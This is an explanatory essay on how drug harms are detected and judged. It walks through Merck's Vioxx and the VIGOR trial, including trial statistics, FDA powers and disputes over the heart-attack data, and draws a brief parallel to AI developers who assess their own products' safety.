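# Revenue pressure and safety evidence at Merck and Purdue, and what carries over to AI developers

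## How a product's harms are detected and who judges them

Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib, an anti-inflammatory painkiller that the American drug company Merck began selling in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. OxyContin is a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone. Purdue Pharma launched it in 1996, claiming without a supporting study that it was less addictive than other opioids. Purdue later admitted intent to mislead, but people still dispute whether Merck acted in good faith. Both cases bear on a current worry about advanced AI developers, which also profit from products whose safety they judge themselves. Understanding either case requires knowing how people find evidence that a drug does harm and who has the power to act on that evidence.

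### Why case reports miss a common harm

When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the patient or the doctor can choose to report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs for sale. Manufacturers must report a serious reaction within 15 days of learning of it if the drug's official warnings don't list it. In *Drug Safety* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 400,000 reports a year.

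Such reports work well when the harm is rare and strange. Thalidomide was a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea in the late 1950s. In January 1962, *The Lancet* printed a letter from a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, about 52 malformed children whose mothers had taken the drug (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022, *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*). Such malformations are so unusual that a few dozen cases with one drug in common were by themselves strong evidence that the drug was the cause.

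Heart attacks are harder to trace to a drug because they are already common. To use invented numbers, suppose a million people in their late sixties take a painkiller for a year, and 10,000 of them would have had a heart attack anyway. If the drug raises the risk by half, there are 15,000 heart attacks. The extra 5,000 look just like the rest, in elderly patients who may smoke or have high blood pressure, so no doctor has a reason to blame the painkiller. Now suppose the drug also causes 50 cases of a liver failure that normally strikes one person in a million. Someone would probably notice those within months, even though the drug caused 100 times as many heart attacks.

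Counting the reports more carefully doesn't solve this, because doctors report only some of what they see. The FDA can divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions, but the result still depends on how much doctors report. The agency ran into this problem with Vioxx in 2001, when its drug safety staff reviewed reports of serious cardiovascular events among users. They concluded that the reports could not establish a causal link, since arthritis patients tend to be old and old people often have heart disease. That conclusion offered little reassurance, because reports of this type could hardly have settled the question either way.

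### What a randomized trial adds

In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo (a dummy pill) or another drug. With enough patients, each group ends up with about the same share of smokers, diabetics and people with bad arteries. If one group then has clearly more heart attacks, the treatment is the likely cause. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) gives the example of a new diabetes drug. Diabetics already have a higher risk of heart attack, so nobody can attribute one participant's heart attack to the drug, but an imbalance between the groups is cause for concern.

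A comparison without randomization is weaker evidence, even if it is very large. Observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy benefited women. In 2002 a randomized trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found that it may raise the risk of heart disease and cancer. According to GAO, the likely explanation for the difference is that women who chose the therapy were already healthier and better educated.

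Trials can also miss harms because they tend to be short and often leave out the sicker patients who will later take the drug. For a drug meant for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening, the FDA generally recommended that 1,500 people take it before approval, of whom only 100 needed to take it for a full year. At a yearly heart attack risk of 1%, those 100 people would have about one heart attack. If the drug doubled the risk, they would have about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So a moderate rise in heart attacks will usually be discovered only after sales have begun, if somebody runs a much larger trial.

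### One invented trial, counted two ways

Suppose 2,000 arthritis patients join a two-year trial, 1,000 on a new painkiller and 1,000 on placebo. By the end, 24 people in the painkiller group and 10 in the placebo group have had a heart attack. The absolute risk is 2.4% in one group and 1.0% in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk, 2.4. Subtracting gives the absolute difference, 1.4 percentage points, or 14 extra heart attacks for every 1,000 people treated. (Trial reports often use a hazard ratio instead, which reads much like a relative risk but also takes account of when the events occur.)

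People can pick whichever of these figures supports their case. "The drug more than doubles the risk" and "over 97% of users had no heart attack" are both true of this trial. Readers need both the relative and the absolute figure. *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* (Varga, Sabzwari and Vargova, 2017) reports both for one trial, with 1.5 clot-related events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx against 0.78 on placebo, and a relative risk of 1.92.

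Thirty-four heart attacks are not many, and luck could have moved several of them from one group to the other. The confidence interval puts a size on that uncertainty: it is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, usually given at 95%. For a relative risk the standard calculation goes like this:

- Take the square root of 1/24 − 1/1,000 + 1/10 − 1/1,000, which is 0.374.
- Multiply by 1.96, the figure that corresponds to 95%, to get 0.73.
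- Raise *e* (2.718) to that power, which gives 2.08.
- Divide the relative risk by 2.08 for the lower end and multiply it by 2.08 for the upper end.

The interval runs from 1.15 to 4.99. It excludes 1, the relative risk of a drug with no effect, so researchers would call the excess statistically significant. In this formula, the interval's width depends almost entirely on the numbers of heart attacks, not the number of patients, so a trial with many patients but few events still gives an imprecise estimate.

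Patients in trials often stop taking their pills because of side effects or because the pills don't help. Suppose that 9 of the 24 heart attacks in the painkiller group, and 1 of the 10 in the placebo group, came more than 14 days after the patient's last pill. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every event in the group to which the patient was randomized, including events after the patient stops the drug, so it includes all 34. An on-treatment analysis counts only events that occur while patients take the drug or within a short window afterwards. With a 14-day window, it includes 15 heart attacks in the painkiller group and 9 in the placebo group. The relative risk drops to 1.67 and the confidence interval now includes 1, so the harm is no longer statistically significant.

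On-treatment counting can be a legitimate choice. It misses real cases if the drug does damage that outlasts the last pill, and it undoes part of the randomization, since the people who quit may be the ones who were already getting ill. But if the danger ends when the patient stops, intention-to-treat counting dilutes it with months in which nobody was exposed. Suppose instead that the groups had 15 and 5 heart attacks on treatment and then 10 each afterwards. The harm would be clearer in the on-treatment count, at 15 against 5, than in the intention-to-treat count, at 25 against 15.

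| How the harm behaves | Counting method | Heart attacks, painkiller | Heart attacks, placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlasts the drug | Intention-to-treat | 24 | 10 | 2.40 (1.15 to 4.99) |
| Outlasts the drug | On-treatment | 15 | 9 | 1.67 (0.73 to 3.79) |
| Ends with the drug | Intention-to-treat | 25 | 15 | 1.67 (0.88 to 3.14) |
| Ends with the drug | On-treatment | 15 | 5 | 3.00 (1.09 to 8.22) |

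(Each row divides by 1,000 patients per group. A real on-treatment analysis would normally divide by the time patients spent on the drug, which shifts the figures somewhat.)

Usually nobody knows beforehand how long a harm will last, which is a good reason to keep following patients who stop treatment, to fix the counting rule before anyone sees the results, and to publish both counts. Neither of the non-significant rows shows that the painkiller is safe. An interval from 0.73 to 3.79 is compatible with anything from a slight benefit to a nearly fourfold risk.

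### Signals, and who watches a trial while it runs

A safety signal is evidence that a product may cause a harm, strong enough to need investigation but not to prove it. Fifteen heart attacks against nine would be a reasonable example. A cluster of case reports or a finding about how the drug acts in the body can also be a signal.

GAO found that the FDA had no established criteria for which safety action to take after a signal of possible harm, or when to take it, and that decisions often depended on the judgement of whoever was reviewing the data. The office that approved new drugs also decided what to do about safety problems after approval. The separate drug safety office could only advise, and had 106 staff compared with the approving office's 715. In March 2004, the safety office's staff recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind, for the painkiller Bextra, after estimating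 that serious skin reactions were 8 to 13 times more frequent with it than with similar drugs. The approving office took about five months to agree.

To prevent bias during a trial, patients and their doctors normally don't know who is getting which treatment, and the company shouldn't see the running comparison either. But somebody has to check whether one group is dying faster. A data and safety monitoring board, which is independent of the company, sees unblinded results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. The board can also recommend a milder step, such as lowering the dose, excluding vulnerable patients, or giving participants a new warning.

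Checking a trial's data repeatedly raises the probability of at least one false positive. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, that probability is about 14%. Boards therefore demand very strong evidence that a drug works before they end a trial early for that reason. FDA guidance says that less rigorous proof is usually enough to stop a trial for harm, because participants are exposed to the danger while it continues.

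The company that sponsors a trial appoints the members of these boards, and the boards only make recommendations. The FDA requires a board only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. It considers one generally unnecessary in trials of symptom relief, including many painkiller trials, unless the participants are at elevated risk.

### The label, and what the FDA could order before 2007

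A prescription drug's label is its FDA-approved prescribing information, which lists the drug's uses, doses and risks. Doctors can prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company's advertisements and sales representatives have to stay consistent with the label. A single sentence in it can therefore be worth a lot of money. A favourable sentence gives the sales force something to tell doctors, and a boxed warning, among other effects, bars the company from running short "reminder" advertisements. Selling a drug with false or misleading labeling is misbranding, which is a felony if the seller intends to defraud or mislead. Purdue admitted misbranding OxyContin with that intent.

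Companies generally need the FDA's approval before they change a drug's label, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in a brief to the Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine*. However, a company may strengthen a warning without waiting for approval. In its 2009 decision, the Court found that Wyeth could have added a stronger warning to the label of its anti-nausea drug on its own, and that a manufacturer is responsible for the content of its label at all times.

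The FDA had no matching power to impose a warning. Before the law changed in 2007, its position after approval was roughly this:

- It could withdraw approval of an unsafe drug, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The government could suspend approval at once only for an imminent hazard to public health, and had used that power a single time, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin.
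- It could not dictate the wording of a label or order a company to restrict distribution. It could ask, and negotiate.
- It could not, in general, order a new study of a suspected risk. The exceptions were drugs with accelerated approval, drugs approved on animal evidence of effectiveness, and some studies in children.

Companies often promised studies voluntarily. According to an estimate that GAO cites, they completed only 24% of the studies agreed between 1991 and 2003.

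FDA officials disagreed in public about whether the agency needed more authority over drug labels. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in March 2005 that the agency could not tell a company what its label had to look like. Her example was the Vioxx label, which the FDA and Merck negotiated from February 2001 to April 2002, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*. Two days later, another senior official, Janet Woodcock, told the same committee that the agency needed no new authority, according to California Healthline's *Top FDA Official Testifies That Agency Requires No New Authority*.

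Woodcock's position has some merit. A company that refuses a reasonable warning risks losing the drug altogether, and CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power* reports that Kweder herself said negotiation usually caused no trouble. All ten drugs that left the market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006 were withdrawn by their makers. But withdrawal also takes a drug away from patients it helps, and the threat of it is least believable when the evidence is still in dispute, which is when a prompt warning or a new study would be most useful. Congress took a position closer to Kweder's in the 2007 law, which let the FDA require studies after approval and order label changes in response to new safety information.

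### The company's position

A drug company has a conflict of interest at every one of these steps. It designs most of the trials, so it chooses the comparison drug, the length, the patients to exclude and the rule for counting events. The 14-day window in the invented trial is one line in a protocol that the company writes. The company then holds the data and proposes the wording of the warnings. The FDA reviews all this but doesn't run its own clinical trials. By one estimate that GAO cites, a long-term safety trial cost $3 million to $7 million, while the FDA's contracts for outside safety research averaged about $1.1 million a year. Industry fees covered more than half the spending of the office that approved new drugs. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, argued that the FDA too often treated the industry as its client, a criticism that Coca and colleagues repeat.

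Companies have some incentive to disclose dangers, because hiding them risks lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Company trials also uncover many of the harms that regulators later act on. Merck paid for the trial that first showed the excess of heart attacks among Vioxx users, although it was looking for evidence that the drug was easier on the stomach. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check a company's safety decisions closely, but it isn't enough to establish whether a particular decision was dishonest.

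Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also test their own products and decide whether to release them. A developer sets its own rules for this in a safety framework, a document that specifies the safeguards each dangerous capability requires before the company trains or releases a model.

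## The heart risk Merck foresaw and the trial that showed it, 1996 to 2000

Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain with less harm to the stomach than older painkillers. Ibuprofen, naproxen and other non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) can damage the stomach and cause bleeding ulcers. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, November 2000), the report of Merck's main stomach trial, cites an estimate of 16,500 deaths a year from such damage in the United States. Scientists thought they knew how to keep the pain relief and avoid the ulcers. The same biology also gave them reasons to expect more heart attacks, and people at Merck were writing about that possibility more than two years before the trial began.

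### How sparing the stomach could promote clots

NSAIDs relieve pain by blocking cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make several hormone-like substances. The enzyme has two main forms. COX-1 is always active in many tissues, including the stomach, where it helps maintain the lining. COX-2 appears mostly in inflamed tissue, and its products cause pain and swelling. Older NSAIDs block both forms. A drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve pain without harming the stomach. Vioxx and its rival Celebrex are drugs of this kind.

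But both enzymes also affect clotting. Merck set out the theoretical danger in its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), which it wrote after withdrawing Vioxx. The argument goes like this:

- Platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which narrows blood vessels and encourages clumping.
- Prostacyclin has the opposite effects, and the body makes much of it with COX-2.
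- A COX-2 inhibitor therefore lowers prostacyclin but leaves thromboxane as it was.
- With the brake weakened and the accelerator untouched, clots may form more easily. A clot in an artery of the heart causes a heart attack.

Older NSAIDs also lower prostacyclin, but they lower thromboxane too, so the balance between the two may stay the same. Aspirin permanently disables the COX-1 in platelets, which is why people at risk of a heart attack take small daily doses of it.

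There was also a less alarming reason to expect more heart attacks on Vioxx than on an older drug. If some NSAIDs protect the heart a little, as aspirin does, Vioxx would lack that protection without itself doing any harm. According to Merck, this was the only form of the concern being discussed when its large trials of Vioxx began in June 1995. A trial against naproxen would show more heart attacks on Vioxx whether Vioxx caused them or merely lacked a protective effect that naproxen had. Only a comparison with placebo, or with a drug known to have no effect on the heart, can distinguish the two explanations.

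### The urine study

The first human evidence for the clotting hypothesis came from research by Merck and outside scientists on how Vioxx affects kidney function. They also measured a breakdown product of prostacyclin in the urine of healthy volunteers, and found that COX-2 inhibitors reduced it by 50% to 70%. The drop was surprising because earlier laboratory work had found COX-2 in the cells that line blood vessels only under certain conditions.

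The result worried Garret FitzGerald, the University of Pennsylvania researcher behind the study. According to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008), he took it to Merck before publishing and resisted requests to tone down his conclusion and drop references to other work that supported it. He also suggested that Merck and a competitor examine the risk. Both turned him down, though Merck did follow up the finding without him.

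The urine result was a fairly weak safety signal because it didn't show which tissue had stopped making prostacyclin, and artery walls matter most for clotting. Merck's later experiments in rabbits and dogs suggested that arteries make prostacyclin with COX-1, which Vioxx spares, but work on human cells suggested that they use COX-2. Merck still considered the question open in 2005.

Merck gave the urine data to the FDA with its application to sell Vioxx in November 1998. It also checked its completed trials, which covered about 5,400 patients with osteoarthritis, for signs of the effect. Serious clotting events had occurred in 34 of 3,357 patients on Vioxx and 16 of 1,564 on older NSAIDs, a relative risk of 0.92 with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.67. Against placebo, the relative risk was 1.06. Merck correctly concluded that these data did not support the clotting hypothesis, but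 they were a weak test of it. The placebo patients contributed only four events and 156 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). The confidence interval for the placebo comparison was 0.34 to 3.23, so the data were compatible with even a tripling of the risk. The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999.

In the second half of 1998, Merck also set up panels of outside specialists to judge every suspected clotting event in its future COX-2 trials without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Its stated reasons included the possible imbalance between prostacyclin and thromboxane. This counts in Merck's favour, because a company determined not to find a problem would have had little reason to do it. But Merck planned to pool the events from many trials rather than analyse each trial separately.

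### The messages about aspirin

Merck needed a large trial to show that Vioxx prevented ulcers, and it had to decide whether the patients could take low-dose aspirin. Aspirin injures the stomach, so allowing it would weaken the evidence that Vioxx is gentler. A 1996 Merck memo made this point, according to *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*, California Healthline's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. But forbidding aspirin could expose a difference in heart attacks. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) quotes 1996 messages in which Merck officials saw a "substantial chance" of "significantly higher rates" of heart attack in the Vioxx group.

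On 25 February 1997 Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, argued for allowing aspirin in the trial. He told colleagues that everyone takes it in the real world and that without it "you will get more thrombotic events [harmful clots] and kill the drug". Alise Reicin, a Merck scientist who later co-wrote the report of the trial, replied that another option was to exclude patients at high risk of heart disease. She said this might lower the number of events so that a difference between the two groups "would not be evident".

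Berman, a pharmacologist and harsh critic of Merck, takes these messages as evidence that the company's scientists knew early that Vioxx could kill. On this reading, Reicin was proposing a trial that would fail to detect a harm she expected. The trial Merck later ran did exclude some of the people most likely to have a heart attack, although many such people would take the drug once it was on sale.

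A more innocent reading explains a good deal of this. A clean test of stomach safety has to forbid aspirin, and it can't ethically enrol patients who need aspirin for their hearts, so the trial's purpose required excluding them. A later Merck trial supported the concern about aspirin, as patients who took Vioxx with low-dose aspirin developed about as many ulcers as patients on ibuprofen alone. Morrison's prediction of more clots fits the belief that Vioxx merely lacked aspirin's protection, and he was arguing for a trial closer to ordinary medical practice. The 1996 messages probably predate the urine results, which Prospect dates to 1997.

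This second reading explains most of the messages but does not easily explain Reicin's. She named as an advantage that a difference between the groups would not show up. A doctor choosing between two painkillers would want to know about that difference even if it came entirely from missing protection.

The messages need to be read with some caution because they became public through patients' lawsuits against Merck. The company disclosed 20 million pages of documents, according to Prospect, and the patients' lawyers naturally chose the most damaging. One reader who responded to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), a critical article in the *BMJ*, objected that its authors had worked for the plaintiffs and told the plaintiffs' story. Merck's public defence, *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006), called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false" but did not discuss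 the messages.

The exclusions Merck finally adopted were narrower than "high risk" suggests. Merck excluded people who needed aspirin, those who had had a heart attack or bypass surgery in the past year, and those who had had a stroke or similar event in the past two years. About one participant in seven still had either a history of arterial disease or at least two risk factors for heart disease. Four percent of participants met the FDA's criteria for taking aspirin but weren't taking it, and they accounted for 38% of the heart attack patients in the published count.

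### What Merck needed from the trial

Vioxx relieved pain about as well as the older drugs and cost far more. Kirchner wrote in *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors, that given equal effectiveness, the choice "comes down to economics". The only argument for paying more was that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, yet its first label carried a warning about ulcers. Merck hoped the trial would get that warning removed and win approval for treating rheumatoid arthritis, which would open up another large group of patients.

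Merck was also competing with Pfizer, which had released Celebrex shortly before Vioxx came out. The results of a large trial of Celebrex's effects on the stomach appeared in a leading journal two months before the results of Merck's trial. At the same time, Merck was losing protection from cheap copies of its older drugs. Its US patents on the blood pressure drug Vasotec and the cholesterol drug Mevacor, both former best-sellers, expired in 2000 and 2001.

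According to Prospect, Vioxx had brought in about $2 billion in the United States by the end of 2000 and earned more than $2 billion in 2001. By then it was Merck's second biggest seller, and its patent had 12 years to run. Steady sales at that level would have brought in at least $24 billion over those 12 years. This is rough arithmetic, not a Merck forecast, but it gives an idea of how much revenue could depend on a sentence on the label.

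Aspirin was a commercial problem for Merck as well as a scientific one. If doctors decided Vioxx users with heart disease should also take aspirin, those patients would lose much of the drug's stomach benefit, and with it most of their reason to pay for Vioxx.

### VIGOR

Merck called the trial VIGOR, for Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research. Between January and July 1999, doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis who were at least 50 years old, or at least 40 if they were on long-term steroids. Of these, 4,047 were randomly assigned to 50 mg of Vioxx once a day and 4,029 to an ordinary dose of naproxen, 500 mg twice a day. There was no placebo-only group. Merck had consulted the FDA about the Vioxx dose, which was twice the highest recommended for long-term use and so made the trial a tougher test of stomach safety. Half of the patients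 were in the trial for at least nine months, and the longest for 13.

The two drugs worked equally well against arthritis, and Vioxx was clearly better for the stomach. In the main analysis, which covered the time on treatment plus a 14-day window, 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen had a confirmed ulcer, bleed, perforation or obstruction, a relative risk of 0.46 (0.33 to 0.64). The most serious of these, which the researchers called complicated events, affected 16 patients on Vioxx and 37 on naproxen. An intention-to-treat analysis gave similar results.

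The heart results favored naproxen. Twenty patients on Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with four on naproxen. The published article gave only percentages, from a count that omitted three of the Vioxx heart attacks. The outside panels also confirmed a wider set of serious clotting events, including unstable angina, strokes and clots in the veins, in 45 patients on Vioxx and 19 on naproxen. Berman reports that the FDA's reviewers used a relative risk of 2.37 from this count, with a confidence interval of 1.39 to 4.06. Heart attacks made up most of the excess, since strokes hardly differed, with nine on Vioxx and eight on naproxen. Merck's original plan for VIGOR had no separate analysis of these events, but the trial's data and safety monitoring board asked for one.

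### Events prevented and added per 1,000 patients

To see whether a patient would gain or lose by taking Vioxx, it helps to convert these results into events per 1,000 patients treated for a year. The patients in the Vioxx group spent 2,697 patient-years at risk of clotting events, so 45 events work out at 45 ÷ 2,697 × 1,000, or about 17. The naproxen group's 19 events in 2,698 patient-years come to 7. Repeating the calculation for the other outcomes gives this picture:

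| Outcome per 1,000 patients treated for a year | Naproxen | Vioxx, 50 mg | Difference with Vioxx (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All confirmed upper stomach and gut events | 45 | 21 | 24 fewer (14 to 34) |
| Complicated events only | 14 | 6 | 8 fewer (3 to 13) |
| All serious clotting events | 7 | 17 | 10 more (4 to 15) |
| Heart attacks only | 1.5 | 7.4 | 6 more (2 to 9) |

The first row matches the published estimate that 41 patients would have to take Vioxx instead of naproxen for a year to prevent one stomach event. If every confirmed ulcer counts, Vioxx prevented more than twice as many events as it added. But many of those ulcers healed without a major bleed. If only the complicated stomach events count, Vioxx prevented about eight and added about ten serious clotting events, six of them heart attacks. Most people would probably not accept that exchange, especially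 if they already had heart disease. The death rates were too close to show which drug was better overall, at 0.5% in the Vioxx group and 0.4% in the naproxen group.

These numbers apply to the choice between Vioxx and naproxen regardless of why the heart attacks differed. If naproxen had been preventing heart attacks, a patient who switched to Vioxx would still lose that protection. But the cause matters a great deal for patients who might take Vioxx instead of some other drug, or instead of nothing.

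The table covers patients taking twice the normal long-term dose, and there may have been fewer extra clots at 25 mg. Its figures also average over the whole trial. The FDA's statisticians thought the risk on Vioxx might be rising between months 8 and 12. If so, the table would understate the danger to people who took the drug for years. Merck ran several tests and found no significant change over time, but it admitted the tests had limited statistical power.

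### Scolnick's email and what Merck told the public

Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck Research Laboratories, saw the early results in March 2000 and emailed Reicin and two other colleagues on the 9th that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there". He called the result a shame, noted that such events were rare, and described the effect as "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning that the clotting hypothesis had come true. He added that colleagues had been right about the meaning of the urine data. According to California Healthline, he also wanted more data before presenting the results, so that the world would see an effect of all COX-2 inhibitors, which would have meant that Celebrex had the same problem.

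Merck shared the numbers before the end of March. It issued a press release, sent the data to the FDA, and informed the researchers and ethics committees in its other trials. It also began letting patients in those trials take low-dose aspirin. But it told the public that naproxen had prevented heart attacks, and gave no hint that its research chief had blamed the way Vioxx works.

About a month after Scolnick's email, Merck announced in a news release that it had confirmed the "favorable cardiovascular safety profile" of Vioxx and that there was "NO DIFFERENCE" in cardiovascular events between Vioxx and placebo or older painkillers. California Healthline attributes that finding to VIGOR, but VIGOR had no placebo group and did find a difference from naproxen, so the comparison must have come from other trials. Merck had the osteoarthritis data from 1998, and in March it took a preliminary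 look at two placebo-controlled trials in elderly patients with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems, which showed no increase in events on Vioxx.

The Alzheimer's data gave Merck an honest reason to doubt Scolnick's first reaction, but they did not justify the word "confirmed". Merck could fairly have said that VIGOR showed more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen and that nobody yet knew which drug was responsible. In videotaped testimony that a New Jersey jury saw in 2005, Scolnick acknowledged both early concerns about the drug's heart safety and anger at the FDA for pressing for warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005).

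Merck also discussed a trial specifically to test whether Vioxx was safe for the heart. According to Berman, who draws on *New York Times* reporting, the company feared that such a trial would send the "wrong signal" about its confidence in the drug, and its staff saw no "compelling marketing need" for one while they were competing with Celebrex. A large trial of this kind against placebo would have been the most direct way to find out whether Scolnick had been right.

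## How Merck explained and counted heart attacks and deaths, 2000 to 2003

Merck told the public that naproxen had prevented heart attacks in VIGOR. If that was true, Vioxx may not have caused any. Arithmetic provides a partial test of this explanation.

### How protective naproxen would have to be

VIGOR's two groups were almost the same size, with 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, the naproxen group would also have had about 20 heart attacks without naproxen. Naproxen would therefore have had to prevent about 16 of them, or 80%.

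*Aspirin for Primary Prevention of Coronary Heart Disease* (Sanmuganathan et al., 2001) combined four randomized trials and found that aspirin prevented about 30% of heart attacks. If naproxen were equally protective, the patients who had four heart attacks while taking it would have had about six without it, not 20.

Four heart attacks is a small number, though, and luck may have made naproxen look better than it is. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the VIGOR article, put the relative risk at 5.00, with a confidence interval of 1.68 to 20.13. To account for a given relative risk, naproxen would have to prevent a share of heart attacks equal to 1 minus 1 divided by that risk. Even at the low end of the interval, 1.68, that share is 40%.

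Alternatively, if naproxen protects the heart exactly as well as aspirin, multiplying the relative risk by 0.7 removes naproxen's effect and gives an estimate for Vioxx compared with no treatment. The table shows both calculations for the heart attacks in the published article and for all the heart attacks.

| Count | Vioxx | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) | Share of heart attacks naproxen would have to prevent | Relative risk left for Vioxx if naproxen equals aspirin |
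|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published article | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 76% (28% to 94%) | 3.0 (0.97 to 12.2) |
| All heart attacks | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) | 80% (40% to 95%) | 3.5 (1.2 to 14.1) |

On the published count, an aspirin-sized benefit from naproxen falls just inside the 95% interval, and the remaining excess on Vioxx is not statistically significant. On the full count, that benefit falls just outside the interval. The difference between these results should not be given much weight, because values just inside and just outside a 95% interval fit the data almost equally well, and aspirin's own effect is uncertain. (One of the four aspirin trials, in American doctors, found a 44% reduction, which falls inside the interval on both counts.) But on either count, the best estimate is that naproxen's protection explains only a small part of the difference between the two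 drugs.

### What researchers knew about naproxen, and what they found later

Merck's explanation that naproxen protected the heart had a plausible mechanism. *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, 2001) cites laboratory results from the FDA's files in which naproxen reduced platelet clumping by 93%, low-dose aspirin by 92%, and two other NSAIDs, ibuprofen and diclofenac, by about 80% and 40%. A drug probably has to suppress thromboxane almost completely, all day, to protect the heart, so naproxen might help where ibuprofen and diclofenac would not. In one trial, flurbiprofen, another older NSAID, reduced heart attacks by 70% over six months compared with placebo. That is close to the effect Merck's explanation required of naproxen, although flurbiprofen is a different drug.

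The platelet results are also a problem for the explanation. If naproxen affects platelets about as much as aspirin does, it should prevent about as many heart attacks as aspirin, which is far fewer than 80%. Nobody had tested even that prediction. Shari Targum, who reviewed the heart data for the FDA in February 2001, noted that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's hypothesis, according to Berman. She added that naproxen would be the preferred drug as far as the heart was concerned.

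Researchers then looked in medical records for an effect from naproxen, and the first results were encouraging for Merck. *Risk of new acute myocardial infarction hospitalization*, a later Taiwanese study, lists two studies from 2002. One found 16% fewer heart attacks among naproxen users, and the other found 39% fewer clotting events. Eleven such studies combined showed a 14% reduction.

In *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events in the Randomized, Controlled Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Inflammatory Prevention Trial*, the ADAPT Research Group (2006) described flaws in the studies that found the largest reductions. One compared naproxen users mainly with ibuprofen users instead of people taking neither drug. Another counted some kinds of bleeding around the brain together with clotting events. In a third, people who had stopped taking naproxen long before seemed as well protected as people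 still taking it. Naproxen's effect on platelets can't last that long, so the likelier explanation is that the people who took naproxen were healthier to begin with.

As more studies came in, naproxen's apparent benefit disappeared. Varas-Lorenzo, Riera-Guardia and colleagues (2013), in *Myocardial infarction and individual nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs meta-analysis of observational studies*, put the relative risk of a heart attack on naproxen at 1.06 (0.94 to 1.20), compared with taking no NSAID. *Use of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs That Elevate Cardiovascular Risk* reviews six pooled analyses, five of which found that naproxen neither raised nor lowered the risk. Naproxen may still offer some protection at VIGOR's full daily dose, since many people in these studies presumably took less or took it irregularly. ADAPT, a randomized trial, recorded more cardiovascular events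 on naproxen than on placebo. But the researchers stopped it early, and Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, argued that this made its data impossible to interpret reliably.

In *Failing the Public Health*, Topol (2004) recalls that Merck responded to each observational study linking Vioxx to heart attacks by calling it flawed and insisting that only randomized trials could settle the matter. By that standard, the early naproxen studies could not have supported Merck's explanation either.

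### The three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article

The VIGOR article made the heart risk hard to see. For stomach events, it gave the risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, which is the usual way round. For heart attacks, it gave the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, 0.2, so readers had to invert the figure to see the increase. Berman can find no reasonable explanation for the switch. The researchers may have believed that naproxen protected the heart and meant to report that benefit. If so, they presented the number in a way that assumed the conclusion in dispute.

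The authors also left out three heart attacks, all on Vioxx. These happened after 10 February 2000, when the trial's count of heart events closed. The count of stomach events stayed open for longer. The dates that matter, from Curfman and colleagues and a timeline in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, are these:

- **16 May 2000:** Someone deletes some of the cardiovascular data from the manuscript.
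- **18 May:** The authors submit the article.
- **5 July:** A memo shows that at least two of the authors know about the three additional heart attacks. They submit the first of two revisions at least two weeks later.
- **2 August:** Merck sends the FDA data that include the three heart attacks.
- **23 November:** The journal publishes the article without them.
- **8 February 2001:** The FDA posts a review on its website that gives the full count of 20.

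Merck told the regulator within a month of the memo, and the correct figure was on the FDA's website by the following February, but doctors who relied on the journal had the wrong one. In 2001 the journal's editors noticed the extra heart attacks but assumed the authors had learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005 the memo became public in a lawsuit. On 8 December the editors published an expression of concern, a formal notice of doubt about an article, and asked the authors for a correction.

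Merck replied the same day that the three heart attacks fell after a cut-off date fixed in advance, according to another CMAJ report. The authors who didn't work for Merck also stood by the article. One of them, the rheumatologist Thomas Schnitzer, gave his reasons in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said the trial's data and safety monitoring board had chosen the cut-off without telling the investigators, and the authors outside Merck heard about the extra events only six months after publication. He argued that researchers must not change the rules once a trial is over, and that a fivefold risk is essentially the same as a fourfold one anyway. He described the deletion as somebody removing a table with no data in it.

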